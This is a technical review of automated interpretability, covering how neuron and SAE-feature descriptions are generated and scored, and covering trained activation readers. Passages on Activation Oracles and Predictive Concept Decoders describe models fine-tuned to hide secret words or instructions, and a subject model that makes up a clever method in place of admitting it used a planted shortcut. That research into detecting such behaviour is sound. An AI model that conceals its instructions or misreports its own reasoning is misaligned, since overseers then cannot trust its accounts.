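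PRISM gives each neuron five descriptions, so the best one can score well partly by luck. To score a description, the researchers had a model write texts that fit it and checked whether the neuron was more active on these than on ordinary text. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of the five descriptions averaged 0.85, but when the researchers swapped in descriptions of other neurons, the best of five still averaged 0.65. The mean over all five was 0.65 for the real descriptions and 0.52 for the swapped ones. PRISM's descriptions therefore capture something real about the neuron, but a typical one is only a modest guide to when the neuron activates.

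PRISM also takes all its passages from the top 1%, so it can separate several meanings that all produce strong activations, but it can't detect a meaning that produces only weak ones.

### What a unit makes the model write

All of these methods describe the inputs that activate a unit and leave out its effect on what the model writes next. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates on text about business and competition and makes the model more likely to write about war. A user would need to know both to see that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

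They tested two ways of getting at the output side. The cheaper one, VocabProj, needs no text at all. It takes the feature's direction v and computes

w = W · LayerNorm(v),

where LayerNorm is the model's final normalisation step and W is the matrix that the model uses to turn its last activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest entries of w belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most directly, and the lowest to those it suppresses. An explainer reads the top and bottom 50 and writes a description.

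The second method, TokenChange, runs 32 short random prompts through the model with the feature held at a high value and records which tokens' scores change most on average. Unlike VocabProj, it takes into account what later layers do with the feature, which may be why VocabProj does worse on features from early layers.

To compare the methods, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used one test for inputs and one for outputs. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five produced higher activations on average. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the subject model wrote, and did the same with two random features. A judge then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

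Descriptions written from activating examples did better on the input test, while those from VocabProj and TokenChange did better on the output test. For SAE features from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, descriptions from examples passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj and 54.9% for TokenChange. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions from examples passed the input test 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. Combining all three kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. The one exception was on the input test, where Transluce's descriptions, which the scorer had selected for predicting activations, remained the best.

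Even a description that fits the inputs well may therefore be a poor guide to steering. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) had already shown that the neurons GPT-4 described in GPT-2 lacked causal influence on the concepts in their descriptions. Paulo and colleagues found a feature whose inputs had no simple description but whose activation made the model write words about reputation. In their sample, features that were hard to describe by their inputs were slightly easier to describe by their effects.

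Looking at a feature's effect on the output can also help with features that seem inactive. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that had never activated on Neuronpedia's text and built prompts from the tokens that each feature promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream, but only 9.1% of those in the MLP layers. In most of the successful cases, the prompt was just a start-of-text marker and one token. This shows that the feature can activate, but is weak evidence that it does anything in ordinary text.

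Output descriptions are also limited, because they work only for features whose effects show up in particular words. They would probably fail for a feature that tracks position in a sentence. Using evidence from both inputs and outputs seems the sensible default, and some tools already do this. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, a prompt modelled on Anthropic's work, gives the explainer the text around each of the strongest activations and the ten tokens the feature promotes most.

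### Descriptions from the feature's direction

VocabProj avoids searching through text but still gives the explainer a list of tokens. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, go further and give it only the feature's direction. They add the direction to the explainer's own activations while it reads a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation. At each chosen token, the activation h becomes

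h′ = h + α n v,

where v is the feature's direction scaled to length one, n is the average length of the activations at those tokens, and α sets the strength, normally 0.2. The operation is the same as steering, but here the aim is to have the model describe the vector.

An ordinary model can rarely do this, so Meng and colleagues trained one. The explainer starts as a copy of the subject model. They froze the layers up to the point where they insert the direction, so that the direction would keep its meaning, and trained the later layers to describe the feature. The training descriptions came from Neuronpedia, after a language model had filtered out the vague and poorly supported ones.

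The researchers ran the main experiment on Gemma 3 27B, varying the number of training pairs, each a direction and its description. The table gives the percentage of unseen features for which a judge found that the explainer's description agreed with Neuronpedia's. The first sample of features met the same quality standard as the training data, and the other two met a stricter one. Priority features are those that the SAE's training favours for reconstructing activations.

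| Training pairs | Standard sample | Stricter sample | Stricter sample, priority features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,500 | 36.4 | 41.3 | 74.0 |
| 3,000 | 38.4 | 40.7 | 76.0 |
| 6,000 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 76.0 |
| 12,000 | 48.1 | 49.2 | 80.5 |
| 24,000 | 51.0 | 50.6 | 78.5 |
| 48,000 | 52.3 | 56.1 | 80.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the first 1,500 pairs. Training on 32 times as many adds about 15 points on the two broader samples and much less on the priority features. The differences between neighbouring rows may be partly noise, because Meng and colleagues trained each version only once. All three samples leave out features whose Neuronpedia descriptions failed the filter, so the success rate over a whole SAE could be lower.

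Agreement with Neuronpedia is an imperfect measure of whether a description is correct. Neuronpedia describes one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained explainer wrote "forever". The strongest activation in every passage was on the word "forever", so the explainer's description was arguably better.

Meng and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid the superficial explanations that come from activating examples. This claim seems too strong, because the explainer learned from descriptions that another model had inferred from such examples. If those descriptions consistently omit weak activations or effects on the output, training rewards the explainer for omitting them too. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the explainer may inherit errors from its training data.

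There is some evidence that the explainer learned more than a list of stock phrases. When the researchers added together a direction for love and enthusiasm and a direction for coffee, the explainer wrote "love of coffee". It also worked on a second SAE for the same layer without further training, and agreed with Neuronpedia on 64.4% of that SAE's standard sample. This transfer is its main practical advantage over the example-based procedure, which has to search through text again for every new SAE.

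Using an explainer on a different subject model is harder. Meng and colleagues trained a linear map that converts directions from smaller Gemma models into the 27B model's activation space. With this map, the 27B explainer reached 18.2% agreement on the standard sample for a 1B model, about the same as the 17.6% from an explainer trained on the 1B model itself. For a 4B model, it reached 32.8%, below the 37.6% from the 4B model's own explainer.

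## Scoring whether a description is correct

Scores for descriptions differ in what the scorer must predict and which passages the test contains. The choice of passages has caused most of the problems.

### Simulation

The procedure that Bills and colleagues introduced is known as simulation scoring. Its score is the correlation between the scorer's predictions p and the true activations a,

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²],

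where ā and p̄ are averages and each sum runs over all the tokens in the test. For the invented feature that responds to "bank" and "shore", a scorer might make these predictions from the explainer's first description and from the revised one:

| | The | muddy | bank | and | shore | loan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "the word bank and money" | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.66 |
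| Predicted from "land at the edge of water" | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.99 |

The first description scores 44 / √(67.3 × 66), or about 0.66, and the revised one scores 69.3 / √(67.3 × 73.3), or about 0.99. A score of 0.66 is high for a description that misses "shore" and wrongly includes "loan", and it is more than four times the average for GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons. It is this high because large values dominate a correlation, and the first description gets the largest one right. Correlation also ignores scale, so a scorer that predicted half of every activation would get a 1.

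Simulation is expensive because the scorer must predict an activation for every token. It can make all the predictions in one pass only if the user can see the probabilities it assigns to tokens in its prompt. The providers of the best closed models did not offer this when Paulo and colleagues compared costs. Without those probabilities, the scorer has to work through the passage one token at a time.

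### Cheaper scores

Paulo and colleagues replaced the numbers with a yes-or-no question about whether the feature is active in a passage. An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so a description that separates the passages that activate it from those that don't captures most of what there is to predict.

In detection, the scorer sees a few whole passages and picks out the ones that fit the description. In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the description. A fuzzing test of the invented feature might mark "bank" and "shore" in one passage and "loan" in another.

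In surprisal scoring, a language model calculates how probable a passage is when it follows the description, and again when it follows the stock phrase "Various unrelated sentences". A good description should raise the probability of active passages more than that of silent ones. Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the description and each passage into a list of numbers, then ranks the passages by how similar their lists are to the description's. The score in both methods is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen active passage ranks above a randomly chosen silent one.

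The table gives the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, mostly with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. The last two columns are rank correlations, one with simulation scores over 800 descriptions and the other with people's ratings of 81 descriptions.

| Score | Cost | Agreement with simulation | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, one pass | $3,600 | | 0.60 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | | |
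| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | not given | 0.15 | 0.34 |

The human ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because people used a four-point scale to rate how well a description related to a passage, which is closer to judging plausibility than faithfulness.

Disagreements between scores can help locate a fault. One feature's description, "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing scorer only had to check whether the marks were on a link, while the simulator had to predict which parts of the link activated the feature. Another description, which began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. This was because the scorer could recognise the right verbs once they were marked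 but could not identify which passages would activate the feature.

All of these scores concern the inputs that activate a feature. Paulo and colleagues also devised an intervention score for descriptions of a feature's effect. The subject model continues a set of prompts twice, once normally and once with the feature amplified. The score is the average of

log P(description | steered text) − log P(description | normal text),

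where P is the probability that the scorer assigns to the description after reading the text. A sufficiently strong intervention makes any model repeat the same few words, which are trivially easy to describe. Comparisons are therefore fair only at equal strength, which the researchers measured by how far the intervention shifts the model's next-token probabilities. Descriptions of trained features scored higher than descriptions of random directions, and higher than real descriptions assigned to the wrong features.

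### Why rare features look well described

Detection-style tests usually contain about as many active passages as inactive ones. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, GPT-4o mini describes a neuron and then sorts 20 held-out passages, ten of which activate the neuron, so guessing scores 0.5. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that the score in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, is also the share of held-out passages that a judge classifies correctly.

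Suppose that a judge working from a description flags 80% of active passages and wrongly flags 20% of silent ones. On a balanced test its accuracy is 80%, and 80% of its flags are right. Now suppose that one passage in 1,000 is active. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge flags 80 of the 100 active ones and 19,980 of the 99,900 silent ones. Only about 0.4% of its flags are right. In general, the share of correct flags is

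rf / (rf + q(1 − f)),

where f is the share of passages that are active, r the share of those that the judge flags, and q the share of silent passages that it flags. One in 1,000 is not an extreme case, since Paulo and colleagues report that most of their features were active in less than 0.1% of the data.

If a judge flags none of 100 silent passages, its true rate of wrong flags could still be as high as 3%, by the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, if the judge flags 80% of active passages (r) and one passage in 1,000 is active (f), fewer than 3% of its flags would be right.

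This matters a great deal to anyone who plans to use the description to predict when the feature will be active in ordinary text, but less to someone browsing features for ideas, who mainly wants to know what strong activations have in common.

### Precision, recall and causal effect in GPT-2

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of OpenAI's best neuron descriptions, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. They built two sets of sentences for each neuron. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put each into a sentence. For the second, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fitted the description.

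The neurons activated on 64% of the strings that fitted their descriptions (precision), and the descriptions fitted 50% of the strings that activated the neurons (recall). One neuron, described as responding to four-digit years, activated on "1959" in one sentence but not on "2003" in another. F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. The descriptions were therefore much better than random pairings, but less accurate than a score of 0.8 suggests by a wide margin. The test was strict, because it counted any activation above zero.

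Among these 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score. The narrow range of scores would weaken any correlation, but a user still could not have found the more accurate descriptions by picking those with the highest original scores.

The original scores missed these errors because of how OpenAI chose the test passages. It used ten for each neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The test can reveal the error only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance of that is about 0.5%.

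Huang and colleagues also checked whether the neurons had the effects that their descriptions implied. For descriptions about numbers, verbs, times and places, they found tasks that depend on the concept described. They ran the model on one input while replacing the activations of some neurons with their values from another input. For example, if the chosen neurons represent the year, replacing their activations on "The year after 2023 is" with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model write 2001.

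On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons described as numerical did somewhat better. The descriptions failed to pick out groups of neurons that influenced the model. No single neuron changed the model's behaviour on any task, but groups chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had much larger effects than those chosen by description. The researchers used the test inputs to choose these comparison groups, which gave them an advantage.

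### Which metrics notice a wrong description

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) asked in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* which metrics can detect a description that is too broad or too narrow. They give the example of a neuron that activates on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" has perfect recall, because everything that activates the neuron is an animal, and "dog" has perfect precision, because every dog activates it. Only a metric that penalises both mistakes ranks "pet" first. Many studies have shown people a neuron's most activating inputs and asked whether the description fits, which measures only recall.

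The researchers turned this into two tests and ran them on 18 metrics. They started from correct labels, which record the inputs where a concept is present. In one test they deleted half of the positive labels at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the other they added positive labels at random until the number doubled, to imitate a description that is too broad. A metric passed if its score fell by at least 0.001 on more than 90% of neurons in both tests. The five metrics that passed were correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union, which divides the number of inputs that both activate the neuron and fit the description by the number that do either.

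Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on active and silent inputs, penalized the extra labels on only 54% of real neurons, and AUC on 59%. Both are common ways to report detection and fuzzing results. The cause was again that the neurons activated rarely. In simulations of neurons that activated on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall penalized the extra labels, but for rarer neurons the drop in score shrank towards zero for the metrics that failed.

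Correlation also failed when Oikarinen and colleagues computed it as OpenAI had, on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs. It detected extra labels on only 60% of neurons, down from 99.9%. On neurons whose correct concept was known, its score for ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones fell from 0.88 to 0.66, where 1 is perfect. The problem with simulation scoring therefore comes more from the sampling than from the formula.

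Tests in which a model writes new text to fit the description have the opposite weakness. They can show that such text activates the unit, but they don't detect activating text that the description leaves out. A feature for all days of the week would pass with the description "Wednesday". The input test that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used and the scores for PRISM's descriptions both have this weakness.

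Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. The researchers used true labels, whereas a language model that scores descriptions adds mistakes of its own.

### Features of a network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether high scores show that an SAE has found something the network learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies were the models before training. In others, the researchers replaced each weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance. They described 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

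In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped at every layer tested. A further control showed that the test could produce low scores. When the researchers replaced the trained model's usual list of numbers for each token with new random noise every time the token appeared, scores fell almost to chance.

In the trained model, features in later layers increasingly responded to many different tokens, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while features in the random networks mostly responded to only one or a few. A random network still processes the same word consistently, so an SAE can find a feature for "the word bank", and an explainer can describe it correctly. The high score is then deserved, because it measures how well the description fits the feature. It is not evidence that training produced the feature or that the model uses it.

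Earlier results were more favourable to the scores. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues (2023) could use these scores to tell trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Their own results partly agree, since random networks scored relatively low at the smallest Pythia sizes, though the gap between random and trained networks narrowed as the models grew. They also cite work on chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores can't establish that SAEs find anything beyond what random networks contain.

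Another control randomises the SAE instead of the network. Paulo and colleagues got a median fuzzing score of 0.55 from a completely random SAE on a trained model, compared with 0.76 from a trained SAE and 0.51 from random descriptions. But *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with only some of their parts frozen at random values score nearly as well as fully trained ones, so a completely random SAE may be too weak a baseline.

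### Scores that depend on the test's construction

Some tests contain clues to the right answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The active passages are 17 tokens long and usually centred on the strongest activation, so the middle token is nearly always marked, while in the silent passages it almost never is. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked got a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had done the scoring.

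Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the pipeline's code. If the marks in silent passages were at random positions, the rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. A rule that only counts the marks, and so does not depend on their positions, scored 0.969. OpenAI's simulation data has a similar flaw, because the files list the top-activating passages first. Predicting activity on the first five passages and none on the rest gave a correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations from the descriptions.

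These rules show that a scorer could do well without the description, but not that the language models did so. The language models rarely followed the middle-token clue when it pointed to the wrong answer, though there were only 16 such test items per scorer. A scorer trained on such data is more worrying. Chen trained a small one on Neuronpedia's passages, and its score fell by 63% on passages cut from ordinary text at random points. A version trained without descriptions still reached 83% of the first one's score on held-out Neuronpedia passages.

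The remedy is to cut passages at random points and repeat the test with the descriptions shuffled among features. On passages cut this way, a commercial model called Jev got a correlation of 0.331 when given the right descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. An open model with 8 billion parameters got 0.194 and 0.019, so both models were clearly using the descriptions.

Scores also vary from one run to the next. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scoring about 250 features per experiment in SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B and changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 is perfect, and values below 0.5 are poor. The table gives the results for Pythia and then Apertus.

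| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random sample of active passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Average scores can stay stable while the ranking of features changes. Mean detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text. But with a new sample of passages from the same source, the ten features with the highest detection or simulation scores overlapped with the previous ten no more than chance would predict. For simulation on Pythia, the sample of passages accounted for 59% of the variation in scores and the type of SAE for less than 7%. If a paper reports a small improvement from a new SAE after one run, the improvement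 may be due to the sample of passages.

Some of the unreliability may come from the set-up. Each source supplied 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens, while Paulo and colleagues used 10 million, so rare features would have had few active passages. Low values can also mean that the features were about equally well described, with few stable differences between them. Still, the fuzzing results are hard to reconcile with the recommendation of Paulo and colleagues, who found that fuzzing agreed best with people. If a score changes when someone rewords a description without changing its meaning, a study should report other scores too.

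### A procedure for testing descriptions

No single score covers everything that can go wrong, but a user can combine several tests. Running all of them on millions of features would take too much compute, so it makes sense to run them on a random sample of, say, 1,000 features and use only detection for the rest.

1. **Use held-out text.** Score descriptions on documents that the explainer has not seen. Cut the passages at random points, include weak activations as well as strong ones, and report the results for each separately.

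2. **Include two kinds of silent passage.** Random ones estimate how often the description would raise a false alarm in ordinary text, which requires thousands of passages. At the price that Paulo and colleagues give for detection, 3,000 passages would cost about 18 cents per feature. The other kind is the near miss. For the invented feature, sentences about bank loans would separate "land at the edge of water" from "the word bank", whereas random passages would seldom contain "bank" at all. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding near misses among the passages that activate features with similar directions.

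3. **Run the controls.** Repeat the scoring with shuffled descriptions, and check how well a simple rule does without any description. Then run the whole pipeline, including SAE training, on a copy of the subject model with random weights. If the random network's features score as well, the scores can't support a claim about what the model learned.

4. **Intervene on the unit.** Amplify or suppress it and check whether the output changes as the description implies, using random directions at the same strength for comparison. A description that covers only the inputs may fail this test and still be correct.

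5. **Repeat the test and report the whole distribution.** Draw a second sample of passages and check whether the same features still score well. Then publish every feature's score, along with the number of features that never activated. An average detection score of 0.7 could mean that every description is mediocre, or that half of them score 0.9 and the other half do no better than guessing. In the second case a user can keep the good half, provided that the same features come out on top in both samples.

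## Training a model to answer questions about activations

A feature's description summarises how the feature behaves across many texts. Someone investigating one conversation usually has a narrower question, such as whether the model has assumed that the user is a woman. With an activation reader, the investigator can put an activation into a language model's input in place of a word, then ask about it in ordinary language. The form of the answer depends on the question, such as a yes or no for "Is this sentiment positive?" or a short phrase for "What is the assistant's tone?"

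### Putting an activation where a word would go

A transformer's layers work on lists of numbers, so they can process an activation taken from elsewhere. The user writes a prompt containing a question and a placeholder token, then replaces the placeholder's numbers with the activation. The later layers combine the activation with the words of the question. If the reader model is a copy of the subject model, the activation already has the right length and its entries mean roughly the same thing in both. A reader from another model family usually needs a learned map between the two activation spaces.

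Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, use a model to answer questions about activations without training it for the task. Both insert the activation at the last token of a text into a second prompt, which can be a question or an unfinished sentence such as "The name of the city is" (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*).

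Models that haven't been trained to read activations do so unreliably. SelfIE's answers depend on how strongly the researcher scales the activation, so *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tried five scales, from 1 to 50 times the original, and kept the best answer. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports that when researchers inserted an averaged activation and asked for the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. A prompt that began "The following is a scientific abstract" did better, but 100 of 500 outputs degenerated into repetition. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) cites evidence that familiar word associations can override the inserted activation. These failures are unsurprising because ordinary training never puts an activation from a middle layer into a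 model's input.

### LatentQA: planting the answer

The obvious remedy is to train the reader, but this requires activations paired with correct answers, and nobody can look at an activation and write down what it contains. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) got around this in *LatentQA* by planting the answer. A commercial language model wrote control prompts, which are instructions that give the subject model a trait such as talking like a pirate, along with questions and answers about them. The researchers ran the subject model on these prompts and saved its activations. They then trained the reader to minimise

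−Σ log p(aₜ | a₁ … aₜ₋₁, q, H),

where q is the question, H is the set of activations, a₁, a₂ and so on are the tokens of the known answer, and the sum runs over those tokens. The loss falls as the reader gives the known answer a higher probability.

The reader model sees the activations but not the control prompt. Some activations come from the control prompt itself. Others come only from the conversation that follows, so the reader model has to detect the prompt's effect on the activations of later words.

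Pan and his co-authors found that the reader outperformed probes at uncovering hidden system prompts and recalling facts about things named in a text. They also used it to steer the subject model towards behaviours absent from the training data. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* reports a failure to reproduce LatentQA from its released code and model, but several other groups have trained working readers on LatentQA's data.

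### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted a reader that could answer questions unlike those in its training. Their prompt contains the layer number, a row of question marks as placeholders, and the question. After the reader's second layer, they add the activation v to the placeholder's own activation h, much as Meng and colleagues inserted feature directions, but with v scaled to the length of h:

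h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖.

If h is [3, 4], which has length 5, and v is [0, 20], the result is [3, 9]. The scaling lets the oracle accept activations from any layer, or the difference between two activations, without separate tuning for each.

The researchers trained the oracle on three kinds of task. In the first, it answered LatentQA's questions about system prompts. In the second, it answered yes-or-no questions made from seven classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. In the third, context prediction, it received activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and had to write up to 20 of the tokens before or after them. Context prediction needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. The full set had about a million examples, and training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took ten hours on one GPU.

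They then tested the oracle on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. In one test, copies of Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original Gemma, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, a model followed instructions that it would not reveal, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%. But on one of the three kinds of secret, the oracle did worse than simply having the model continue a user's message that began "The secret is".

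For the PersonaQA test, the researchers fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people. They gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. Accuracy on open models was about 14%, compared with 5% without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but the choice of training tasks made no clear difference there. On Qwen3-8B, replacing some labelled examples with context prediction improved most results, even with the total held at 400,000 examples.

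Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle is often wrong and isn't trained to express uncertainty. It also doesn't show how it reached an answer.

### Forcing answers through a list of concepts

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, tried to make answers traceable by passing all the information through a short list of concepts. Their encoder holds 32,768 concept directions. For each token's activation a, it computes

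a′ = W₂ TopK(W₁a + b).

W₁ and b give every concept a score, TopK sets all but the 16 highest scores to zero, and W₂ turns these 16 into a list, a′, that the decoder can take as input. The decoder, a copy of the subject model with a small trained addition, receives a′ and the question but not a. The encoder does not receive the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many questions.

The first stage of training needs no labelled answers. The researchers cut each web passage into three 16-token pieces and ran the subject model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on the first two. The decoder received the concepts from the middle piece and had to predict the last piece. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about what the subject model had assumed about its user, such as the user's marital status.

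In one experiment, the subject model had to find a large prime number, and the prompt included a "top-secret shortcut" that contained the answer. When asked whether it had used a shortcut, the subject model tended to make up a clever method, while the decoder mentioned the hint far more often. This shows that the decoder can reveal information the subject model leaves out, but here the hint was in the message whose activations the decoder read, so anyone with access to the prompt could have found it. The decoder performed best when the researchers removed the concept list at test time, but without the list, its answers can't be traced.

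Tracing can produce leads. When the subject model refused 50 harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder attributed about half of the refusals to legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts. Huang and colleagues treat this as corroboration, but it is fairly weak because the same description also covers full stops and references to future events. The concept may therefore be active on many harmless requests too.

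The other example is better supported. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked what the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time. Date concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected the error, which is causal evidence independent of the decoder.

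### Whether a model is its own best explainer

Readers usually start as copies of the subject model, partly for convenience. If the privileged access hypothesis is right, a copy should also be more accurate. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tested this by training several explainers to describe SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B from their directions alone. The explainers were then tested on unseen features, whole activations, and differences between two activations. The first column of results shows how closely the descriptions matched existing ones, according to a judge, and the other two show simulation scores. All scores are out of 100.

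| Explainer | SAE features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the subject model) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a pre-trained map | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| SelfIE, best of five scales | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

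The subject model clearly beat Qwen and the much larger Llama, especially on whole activations, which none of the explainers had seen in training. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model in the same family, did just as well. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar activation spaces, not from anything like self-knowledge. The 70B model's results support this, since it scored only 12.6 on whole activations when the map between the two spaces was initialized randomly. The paper also reports an advantage for self-explanation when models predict the effects of replacing activations or removing part of the input.

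### Training needs answers that researchers already have

Researchers can train all these readers only on questions with known answers. The answer may be an instruction that the researchers planted, the label on a film review, the next words of a passage, or a description from an earlier interpretability method. Researchers don't have answers to many of the questions they most want to ask, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't write that down. They have to hope that the readers' skill carries over to new questions, and the secret-word results show that it sometimes does.

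An activation may not contain the answer to a training question, even when that answer is known. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) argues that LatentQA's questions are often about details of a prompt that the activations probably don't retain. The model being trained can then reduce its loss only by guessing, which may teach it to give vague or invented answers.

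Their replacement dataset uses the subject model's written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits the reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Swapping in this dataset raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Using activations from more layers, along with other changes, raised it to 0.435, but the oracle still hallucinated frequently. Natural language autoencoders don't need labelled answers because they are trained on reconstruction.

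### The text-inversion objection

The main objection to activation readers is text inversion, in which a reader may reconstruct the nearby text from an activation and answer from that. The user then learns nothing from a correct answer that they could not have learned from the transcript. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda raised this problem in a 2026 critique of activation oracles, and Bauer and colleagues summarise that critique. The oracles' context-prediction task worsens the problem because it rewards the reader for reconstructing nearby text.

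Li and colleagues tested the objection on questions that earlier work had used to evaluate readers, such as naming the currency of a country mentioned in the text. With Llama 3.1 8B, a reader trained on LatentQA averaged 64%, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama given the text but no activations. With Ministral 8B, the text-only version averaged 68% and the reader 61%.

They then trained a separate model to reconstruct a prompt from its activations, and gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. The Llama matched or beat the LatentQA reader on four of the six kinds of question, and was 8 points behind on the other two. Success on these questions therefore can't rule out that the reader works by inversion, though this result doesn't prove that it does.

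A reader may also answer from its own knowledge instead of the activations. Li and colleagues designed the original PersonaQA to test this. When the invented people had attributes that suited their names, the LatentQA reader named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among people, accuracy fell to 3%, although the subject model had learned the shuffled facts. The reader had apparently been inferring the country from the names. In a reverse test, the researchers trained the reader on facts about invented people that the subject model had never learned. The reader's answers matched those facts 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, even though the activations could not have contained them. Some of these answers may have matched by chance, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

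There is also good evidence that inversion can't explain everything. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three copies of each of four models to conceal different words, then ran them on identical text that contained none of the words. They used verbalizers from NLAs instead of question-answering readers, but the inversion objection applies to both. The verbalizer named a copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations.

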